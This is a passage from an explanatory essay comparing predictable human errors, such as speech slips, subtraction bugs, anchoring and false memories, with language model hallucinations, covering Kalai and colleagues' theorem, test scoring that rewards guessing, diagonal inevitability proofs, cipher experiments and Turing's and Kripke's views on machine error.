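$$a_j(t) = (1-q)\,a_j(t-1) + \sum_i p\,a_i(t-1) + \text{noise}$$

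where $q$ is the share of activation that decays, $p$ is the strength of the connections and the sum runs over the units connected to $j$. The noise is a small random number.

Suppose a speaker wants to say "cat". The model does this in five steps:

1. The features of meaning that belong to a cat receive a burst of activation.
2. Activation spreads to the words. "Cat" receives the most, but "dog" and "rat" receive some because they share features such as being an animal.
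3. The words pass activation on to their sounds, and the sounds pass some of it back. "Cat" activates its vowel and its final "t", which then activate "mat" and "rat".
4. After a fixed number of time steps, the network selects the most active word of the required type, in this case a noun.
5. The selected word receives a new burst, which spreads to its sounds. The network then fills each position in the syllable with the most active sound of the right type.

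The model usually produces "cat". Occasionally the noise makes another word more active, and the model produces that word instead. "Rat" is a more likely error than "dog" or "mat" because it is related to "cat" in both meaning and sound. This pattern fits what Dell and Reich found in real slips.

The 1986 version also explains exchanges. *Word Production* gives the example of "lork yibrary" for "York library". While the speaker is preparing "York", the sounds of "library" are already partly active. If noise makes "l" more active than "y", "l" takes the first position. The network then resets the activation of "l" to zero, as it does for every sound it has used, to prevent repetition. When the speaker reaches "library", "l" is therefore weak and the unused "y" is still active, so "y" takes its place. Only first consonants can compete for the position, so the exchange follows Fromkin's rule.

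In Dell's model, the same connections, decay and noise produce both the correct word "cat" and the mistaken "rat", with no separate component for errors. The model predicts which wrong words are likely, but not which utterances will go wrong, because that depends on the noise.

Other researchers, most prominently Willem Levelt, rejected the backward flow from sounds to words. They argued that speakers check their inner speech before saying it aloud and catch non-words more easily than real words, so slips that form real words get through more often. Speakers certainly do some checking, and *Imperfect Language, Artificial Intelligence, and the Human Mind* (Portillo López, 2025) cites an estimate that they correct more than half of their slips. The two accounts give different reasons why slips tend to form real words, but neither treats slips as random.

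### Subtraction bugs

Slips at least go against the speaker's competence. Many of children's arithmetic errors don't, because they come from bugs, a word John Seely Brown and Richard Burton borrowed from computer programming in 1978. In the most common subtraction bug, the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. The psychologist Ben-Zeev gives the example 63 − 29 = 46. The pupil can't take 9 from 3, so takes 3 from 9 and writes 6, then takes 2 from 6 and writes 4. The right answer is 34.

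The same pupil will work out 305 − 117 as 212 instead of 188, because the digits in each column differ by 2, 1 and 2. But they will correctly work out 78 − 35 as 43, because the top digit in each column is the larger one. A teacher who sets only sums like that will never discover the bug.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say a pupil has a bug only if the bug predicts which sums the pupil will get wrong over a whole test and the exact digits of each wrong answer. If wrong answers were random two-digit numbers, a prediction would match one about once in a hundred times, and five in a row about once in ten billion. Many pupils' errors met this standard. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, reports 76 different subtraction bugs from the work of thousands of pupils.

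About a third of the pupils in VanLehn's data seem to have had a bug, meaning a consistent wrong procedure. He mentions a sample of 375 pupils with bugs, six of whom always borrowed from the leftmost column. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, also counts six pupils with that bug, in a full sample of 1,147. The matching counts suggest that the 375 belong to that sample. The most common bug in the 1985 table, with 115 cases, is taking the smaller digit from the larger.

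The six pupils who borrowed from the leftmost column made an error that VanLehn could trace to their lessons. In 365 − 109, they took the 1 they needed from the 3 instead of the 6, and got 166 instead of 256. Every curriculum VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column sums such as 65 − 19. In those sums the leftmost column is also the next column to the left, so the examples fit both the right rule and the wrong one. The pupils generalised sensibly from what they had seen but picked the wrong rule, which no teacher had taught them.

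VanLehn's theory doesn't explain every bug. His learning model, which generalises from examples, produced only 25 of the 76. On a looser test, he judged that 66 of the 78 bugs known by 1985 were at least simple enough to describe using features that pupils could see in the examples. He found other explanations for five of the other twelve and admitted that he couldn't explain the last seven.

Bugs are also less stable than the comparison with software suggests, since some pupils switch from one bug to another in the middle of a test. Brown and VanLehn explain this by what pupils do when they get stuck. For example, a pupil who has not yet learned to borrow from a zero gets stuck on 305 − 109, where they have to take 1 from the 0 in the tens column. They might skip that step and answer 206, or take the 1 from the 3 instead and answer 106. (The right answer is 196.) The same gap in knowledge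 causes both errors, even though a pupil who makes one and then the other seems inconsistent.

So an inconsistent error is not necessarily an accident. But a theory with enough bugs and ways of switching between them could explain almost any set of answers, including accidental ones. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, point out that computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children were probably making slips, such as VanLehn's example 7 − 3 = 5, and others may have been switching between bugs or following a procedure that nobody had listed. The programs can't determine how many children belong to each group.

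### Biased judgements and false memories

Adults who have finished learning also err in a predictable direction. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. People who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw 65 gave a median of 45%. Offering money for accuracy didn't reduce the difference.

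Tversky and Kahneman used the term "anchoring" for people's tendency to start from a number and not move far enough away from it. People can produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and another group the same time to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, both far below the right answer of 40,320. Students who multiply from the left reach 336 after three numbers in the first case but only 6 in the second, and then have to guess the rest.

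These are medians, and individual estimates vary a good deal around them. An experimenter who knows about anchoring can predict that the group given the higher number will guess higher, but not what any one person will guess. The errors still aren't purely random, because random errors would be as likely to go up as down.

Memory mistakes can also be predictable. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) read people lists of words related to a missing word, such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream" for "sleep". When people wrote down the words they remembered, they included the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second, which used more lists. When they later saw a mixture of old and new words, they claimed to recognise the missing words about as often as the words they had heard. The experimenters had chosen the missing words in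 advance, so they couldn't have produced this result if people's false memories were random.

John Dean's testimony is an example from outside the laboratory. Dean was a lawyer in Richard Nixon's White House, and in 1973 he described his meetings with Nixon to the Senate committee investigating the Watergate scandal. His account was so detailed that reporters compared him to a tape recorder. Then it emerged that Nixon had been recording the meetings. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compared recordings of two of the conversations with Dean's testimony.

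Dean remembered the meeting of 15 September 1972 poorly. He said Nixon had asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and been pleased that the criminal case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the men charged. Neisser found hardly any of this in the corresponding part of the transcript. Yet Dean was right that Nixon knew about and approved of the cover-up. Neisser thought Dean had combined many meetings into a few scenes that fitted what he knew, and had made himself more important in them. He didn't think Dean was lying.

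Psychologists use the word "confabulation" for a false account that the person giving it believes to be true. The term was first used for patients with damaged memories, but healthy people confabulate too, including about their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to pick the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

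It is hard to call any of these errors accidental except in the sense that nobody intended them. Dean wasn't distracted, and a second attempt would probably have produced much the same story. (People often do repeat their wrong answers on a retest.)

### Errors as the price of limited time

One explanation of such biases is that people would do worse overall without them. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, recommend that psychologists ask what a mind should do if thinking takes time and memory is limited. The best method is then the one with the highest value of

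$$\text{expected benefit of the answer} - \text{expected cost of the thinking}$$

and that method will sometimes be biased.

Griffiths and Lieder had already applied this idea to anchoring with two colleagues in 2018. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose someone's first guess is 40 points too low, and each moment of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. Suppose also that they lose 1 unit for each point of error in their final guess and 2 units for each moment of thought. The first moment removes 8 points and is well worth it. The seventh removes about 2.1 points and is only just worth it, and the eighth would remove about 1.7 and isn't. So they should stop after seven moments, with a guess that is still about 8 points too low. Someone who started 40 points too high should stop about 8 points too high. If the penalty for each moment of thought doubles, perhaps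 because they are in a hurry, they should stop after four moments, with an error of about 16 points.

In this example, the person is doing exactly what they should, and their answers still lean towards the starting point every time. The bias comes from how the system works, so it is a built-in error by the definition used for models.

The simplest version of this account doesn't fully explain the wheel of fortune result. If people stop early because thinking takes effort, paying them for accuracy should make them think longer and reduce the bias, but Tversky and Kahneman found that payment didn't reduce it. Epley and Gilovich later found that payment does help when people choose the starting point themselves. For example, someone asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from the boiling point at sea level and know that the answer is lower. When an experimenter supplies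 the number, people may not know whether to adjust up or down, so extra effort doesn't reliably help.

A more general objection is that a theorist who is free to choose the costs can make almost any bias look sensible. The account is convincing only if the theorist measures the costs separately or predicts how the bias will change when the costs change. The account of anchoring partly passes this test. Even if the account fails for a particular bias, that bias is still systematic.

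### Lapses, fatigue and scatter

People also have lapses of attention, which fit the idea of an accident much better. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s by having people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. It moved in regular steps but occasionally made a double jump, which they had to report. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. They could all see a double jump, so the misses were failures of performance, and nobody could have predicted which jump a particular person would miss.

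Engineers who assess the safety of power stations and factories need figures for such failures. Jeremy Williams compiled one widely used set in the 1980s for his Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. These are typical values that he drew from the research literature, not results from a single experiment:

| Type of task | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Completely familiar, well designed and highly practised | 0.04% |
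| Routine and rapid, needing little skill | 2% |
| Fairly simple, but done quickly or with little attention | 9% |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
| Totally unfamiliar and done at speed | 55% |

Williams also listed conditions that raise these chances. A severe shortage of time can multiply them by up to 11, which would increase the error rate on a highly practised task from 0.04% to about 0.44%. Speech seems to be one of people's more reliable skills. Garnham and colleagues searched about 170,000 words of recorded English conversation in 1981 and found fewer than 200 slips, or a little over one per thousand words.

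Rates like these measure how often people go wrong, so they can't show whether the errors are random. A pupil with a subtraction bug and a careless pupil could both get a fifth of their sums wrong. The rates do show that even unpredictable lapses depend on conditions that an employer or designer can change. Similarly, the frequency of a language model's sampling errors depends on the temperature setting.

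Judgements also vary more than most people expect. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that had several underwriters price the same cases. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. This looks like strong evidence for accidental error, since the customer's price depended on which underwriter happened to handle the case.

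But much of that scatter may come from stable differences between people. One underwriter might always charge more, or always be harsh on a particular kind of business. The three authors separate these differences from what they call occasion noise, the day-to-day variation in one person's judgement of the same case, which they think is usually the smaller part. Only occasion noise fits the idea that someone would have got it right on another day.

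Only some human mistakes are accidental, and those only in part. Nobody can predict exactly when a person will have a lapse or make a slip, but the form of a slip is much more predictable, because it depends on how the speaker stores words and assembles sentences. Other errors are built in. A pupil who has learned the wrong way to borrow in subtraction, or a witness with a convincing false memory, may well repeat the same error on another day.

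## Are a model's mistakes built in by its training?

A language model will repeat some of the falsehoods in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that even a base model trained on error-free text would produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A revised version of the paper, with new experiments, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

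### Why error-free text still leads to errors

The argument compares producing only valid statements with deciding whether a given statement is valid. Producing is at least as hard as deciding, because a system that produces only valid statements has in effect separated them from the invalid ones. So if nothing in the training text allows a model to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones, it will produce some invalid ones.

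To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the base model into a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but erroneous ones, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ for the number of texts in each. The training text comes only from $V$. Half of the classifier's test consists of texts from the same source as the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked evenly at random from $E$. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

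$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the base model produces an erroneous text, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the frequency of those same texts in the training source.

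The proof covers both ways the classifier can go wrong. If it accepts an error, the model produces that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice the error's $1/(2|E|)$ share of the test. The classifier can also reject valid texts. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 30% of the training source, and so 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output also falls below the threshold of $1/|E|$. There are only $|V|$ valid texts, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$ if it falls below the threshold, so together they can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output. When errors far outnumber valid texts, this fraction is tiny, and nearly all of the 30% must be false.

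The bound can be very tight, as the example of one person's birthday shows. Suppose the training text never mentions the date. Leaving aside 29 February, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is correct to reject the wrong dates, but it also rejects the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$ and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

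Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model gave the accepted texts too little probability as a group, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the average penalty, and training adjusts the weights to lower that penalty. This is why Kalai and colleagues regard such errors as a consequence of the training objective rather than a defect in the text or the program.

### Birthdays that appear only once

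The size of the problem depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share of one-off facts, here 20%, is called the singleton rate. By Turing's estimate, roughly the same share of further statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays haven't come up before. A base model can only guess those birthdays, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

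The 200 people in the example indicate how many other people the training text has left out. The model is not bound to get the 200 people's own birthdays wrong, since a model that had memorised the text would get them all right.

The formal result includes corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

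where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With only 1,000 examples the third term is about 2.4, so the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. With 100 million examples it shrinks to about 0.015, and a singleton rate of 20% then guarantees an error rate of about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. The simple figure of 20% is really a statement about very large training sets.

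The theorem also explains why some errors are rare. Training text mentions nearly every country's capital many times, so the singleton rate is close to zero, and models seldom get capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns have since largely supported the relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

The theorem explains invented references less well. Authors publicise their work, so most books and articles appear in many places, and the singleton rate for them should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. That may be right, but it is a different explanation from the theorem's.

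A model can also give a wrong answer when it has learned the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models from four families a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time in one version of the test. Missing knowledge can't explain many of these errors, because the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

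### What the theorem leaves open

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors of this kind. This is consistent with the bound because the model is badly calibrated. It puts all its probability on a reply that is uncommon in the training source, so $\delta$ is large and the inequality no longer guarantees any errors. A more useful system could look up answers in a fixed database, do sums with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

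Even for base models, the result depends on two conditions. *Innovation* (2026), which examines Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the bound, notes that hallucination is unavoidable when the model is calibrated and the total probability of unseen facts exceeds an error term. If either condition fails, the bound does not guarantee that the model will hallucinate.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the errors, because the theorem still holds when the text includes such examples. A calibrated model produces "I don't know" about as often as the writers of its training text did, and those writers were not describing gaps in the model's knowledge.

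In post-training, by contrast, engineers can reward the model for abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. Post-training also worsens calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards better answers, but matched it much less closely afterwards. So post-training can remove the hallucinations that pretraining produces, and it does remove many of them. Kalai and colleagues' second claim is about why it doesn't remove more.

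### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know." If a model has a 20% chance of getting a birthday right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave a little.

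A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the chance of being right is $q$, a guess earns $q - L(1-q)$ on average, which is above zero only when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers state the penalty in the question, as some school exams do.

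They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 63.2%. An ordinary leaderboard counts only right answers, so it ranks o4-mini higher. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

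Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The extra instruction led the same weights to produce almost four times as many wrong answers. So training gives a model something closer to a rule for when to guess than a single hallucination rate, and that rule depends on the instructions in the prompt.

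The 2026 paper also includes a test of four leading models, which the researchers ran in February of that year without mentioning any scoring rule. They printed the share of right answers and the share of right answers minus wrong ones, so subtraction gives the rate of wrong answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong after a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% |
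| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% |

These rates apply to obscure questions, and users who ask about everyday matters should see far fewer errors. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The ranking also depends on whether declined questions count toward the total. Claude Opus 4.5 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, mostly because it declined a third of the questions. Of the questions each model answered, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 45% wrong and GPT-5 about 47%.

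For the last column, each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system declined to answer. The check works because many wrong answers change from one attempt to the next. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors by two thirds but also reduced its right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who wanted to top the leaderboard would leave the check out.

When the questions did state a penalty, the models abstained more often, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

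This is good evidence about incentives, but a weaker account of why today's models hallucinate. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the original work as "entirely theoretical". Nobody in these experiments trained one model under ordinary scoring and a matching model under penalties to see whether the second hallucinated less. Developers can also resist the incentive, since OpenAI produced GPT-5-mini, which declined most questions, while the usual leaderboards were in place. Accuracy scoring probably makes hallucinations more common than they need to be, but how much more is unknown.

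### Proofs that every model must be wrong somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) go further and prove that no computable model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They use a diagonal argument, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Imagine a list of every model in some class, at every stage of its training, and a list of every possible question. Write down each model's answer to each question. Then define the "truth" so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Here is the start of such a table for yes-or-no questions:

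| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, because the table's author chose the right answers to make it so. Xu and colleagues then show that each model can be made wrong infinitely often. If an answer can be any piece of text, the author never runs out of answers to choose from. The right answer to question 5 can then differ from the answers of all the first five models, the right answer to question 6 from those of the first six, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own question onward.

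This is consistent with the example of the database that replies "I don't know", because the two groups define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, while Xu and colleagues count any output other than the one correct answer, including "I don't know".

A bigger problem is that the proof constructs its "truth" from the models' own answers. Nothing suggests that birthdays, drug doses or the dates of battles follow such a pattern. Xu and colleagues reply that the limit carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. It does, but it shows only that any given model fails on some question. Their more practical point is that any machine should be expected to make errors on problems that need more computing time than it has, such as some kinds of code-breaking.

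*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws a stronger lesson from the diagonal argument, describing hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional" because it affects infinitely many inputs. But infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would make infinitely many errors, but no user would ever encounter them. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, even where the diagonal proof also holds. They argue that if a real model hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or its algorithm. Their theorem doesn't show that companies have enough good data to achieve this.

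*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also distinguishes the number of errors from their rate. It studies an idealised learner that sees valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For some collections of languages, the learner can't limit itself to a finite number of errors but can bring its error rate down to zero in the long run. For others, it can't guarantee any rate below 100%. The amount of unavoidable error therefore depends on what is being learned, so a proof that errors are inevitable across all subjects is of little use for judging any particular one.

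The diagonal argument also relies on only one fact about language models, that they are computable. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's answers, the same proof applies to that person. The argument therefore can't support the idea that only models' mistakes are built in.

### The pull of probable text

Earlier evidence came from models' behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. ("Autoregression" means predicting each word from the ones before it.) They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

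One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding only requires moving each letter back, so nonsense is no harder to decode than a proverb for anyone who follows the procedure. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

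The size of the shift mattered too. People have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers online, and it is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent and begins with the same letter as the message, but otherwise has little to do with it.

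Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time when it wasn't. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

A system could make this mistake by weighing the coded letters against how common each word is. Suppose the letters favour the right word over a more familiar one by 9 to 1, but the familiar word is 20 times as common in that position. A system that multiplies the two will favour the familiar word by 20 to 9, and produce the right word only 31% of the time. If the right word is instead 20 times as common as the other, the odds in its favour are 180 to 1. The same weighting would be sensible for someone reading smudged handwriting, but it is a mistake here because the cipher's rule determines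 each word exactly.

These figures are now out of date. Models do much better when they write out the steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 got nothing right on most shifts when it had to answer directly, but averaged 32% when the prompt showed it how to decode letter by letter. Developers then began to train models to work through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. Its accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely.

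o1-preview did much better than GPT-4 but still showed a large gap. On several other tasks, the gap between common and rare versions had almost vanished, partly because the tests had become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1-preview again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, a sign of difficulty that accuracy alone wouldn't always show.

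More recently, *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested automatically written instructions for the cipher on a range of models, including some reasoning models. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when counting runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, those models could carry out the procedure better than their unaided answers suggested. There are no comparable figures on whether the best models of late 2026 still do worse when the answer is improbable. A model that writes and runs a short program for the cipher should avoid the problem.

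McCoy and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat language models as a distinct kind of system and not test them as if they were people. Yet they compare the models with human bodies. Our ancestors' spines evolved for walking on four legs, which may be why so many of us have back pain, and our taste for fat and sugar suited a world in which both were scarce. In each case, something shaped for one purpose causes problems when it serves another. The model's error is built in, but people have built-in problems of the same kind.

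### Four sources of built-in error

"Built in by training" can refer to at least four things, and a developer would need a different remedy for each.

The training text is one source of a model's mistakes. It contains many people's biases, as well as myths and mistakes that a base model will copy. It can also mislead without containing anything false. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because writers usually associate short distances with walking, but the person needs the car there. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions with similar traps. DeepSeek's model made this kind of error on 36.4% of them, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a theorem in which the model follows the more frequent of two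 associations, but the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't help the model choose between them. That is close to assuming the error, so the test results are more persuasive.

Even if the training text contained no mistakes, the objective would still lead a base model to make some, because the model has to spread its probability over statements that might be true, and some of them aren't. Text that covers more facts can reduce these errors, but no text includes everyone's birthday. The cipher errors come from both the text and the objective, because the text determines which sentences are common and the objective rewards the model for producing common ones.

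A model's architecture, or design, can make some tasks difficult or impossible. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't reliably complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because the previous two words are "out of" in each case, but one sentence should end with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Modern models can take in far more than two words, but they receive text in chunks called tokens rather than as letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which reaches the model in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning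 model, spelled the word out one letter at a time and correctly counted one. Tokens make letters harder to count, but a model can learn to work around them.

Post-training can add errors as well as remove them. It makes a model repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but it can also teach the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their 2023 analysis because it was much shorter than pretraining, and they conjectured that it had less influence on a model's basic nature. Their own results with o1-preview suggest that later training has more influence than they conjectured. The model was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task on which earlier models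 had done much worse than on the usual kind.

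## Can a system that works as designed be mistaken?

A base model that repeats a falsehood from its training text may have predicted that text well. One could argue that the falsehood is therefore not a mistake, because a mistake is a failure to do one's job and the model did what its engineers built it to do. If so, a model that works as designed makes no mistakes to compare with human ones.

### Turing's two kinds of error

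The mathematician Alan Turing addressed a version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which lists things people said no machine would ever do, such as fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or make mistakes. Turing found the last claim curious, and thought it came from confusing "errors of functioning" with "errors of conclusion".

An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. Turing noted that philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", which are mathematical fictions and by definition can't make errors of functioning. He agreed that machines never make mistakes in that sense.

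An error of conclusion is a false statement in the machine's output. Turing imagined a machine that types "0 = 1" over and over. It follows its design at every step, and every line it types is false. His more realistic example was a machine with a method for drawing general conclusions from particular cases. Any such method will sometimes lead to a false conclusion, even if no part of the machine is faulty. People have the same problem. Turing remarked that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

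He added that errors of conclusion can arise only when the output has a meaning. As a pattern of ink, "0 = 1" is neither true nor false. Someone could therefore argue that models don't make errors of conclusion because their sentences mean nothing, but then the models' correct answers would mean nothing either.

### How anyone knows what a machine should compute

Even an error of functioning requires a standard, because calling a calculator faulty assumes something about what it should compute. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in a 1982 book about Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains his main example. Someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for small numbers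 and 5 for everything else. All the person's earlier sums fit both functions, but if the sceptic is right, the correct answer is 5.

One reply is to look at how the person, or a machine, is disposed to answer sums that haven't come up yet. Kripke answered that people and machines are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose a calculator with a worn part shows 75 for 47 + 38 and gets every other sum right. Judging by its circuits and behaviour, it could be either a faulty adding machine or a perfect machine for an odd function that matches addition except at 47 + 38. People call it faulty because they know its maker wanted it to add. Kripke concluded that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer had in mind, not on the physical machine alone.

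Kripke applied the problem to people as well as machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptical argument is that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life fixes what they mean. One can reject that conclusion and still accept the narrower point that a complete record of what a system does isn't enough to determine which of its outputs are right and which are wrong.

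A design can also fail to do what its designer intended. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely revealed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.3338, but the chip gave 1.3337. Intel's engineers had left some entries out of a table in the design, so chips built exactly as designed still gave wrong answers. Philosophers of computing call such cases miscomputation. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero proposed a classification of miscomputations in 2013 and argued that malfunction is only one type.

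A language model has no blueprint of this sort because nobody writes its weights. Engineers design a training procedure and then find out what it produced. Saying that a model "worked as designed" could therefore mean that it fits the training objective or that it behaves as its developer wanted.

### "The capital of Australia is Sydney"

Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The capital is Canberra, but whether the model made a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it.

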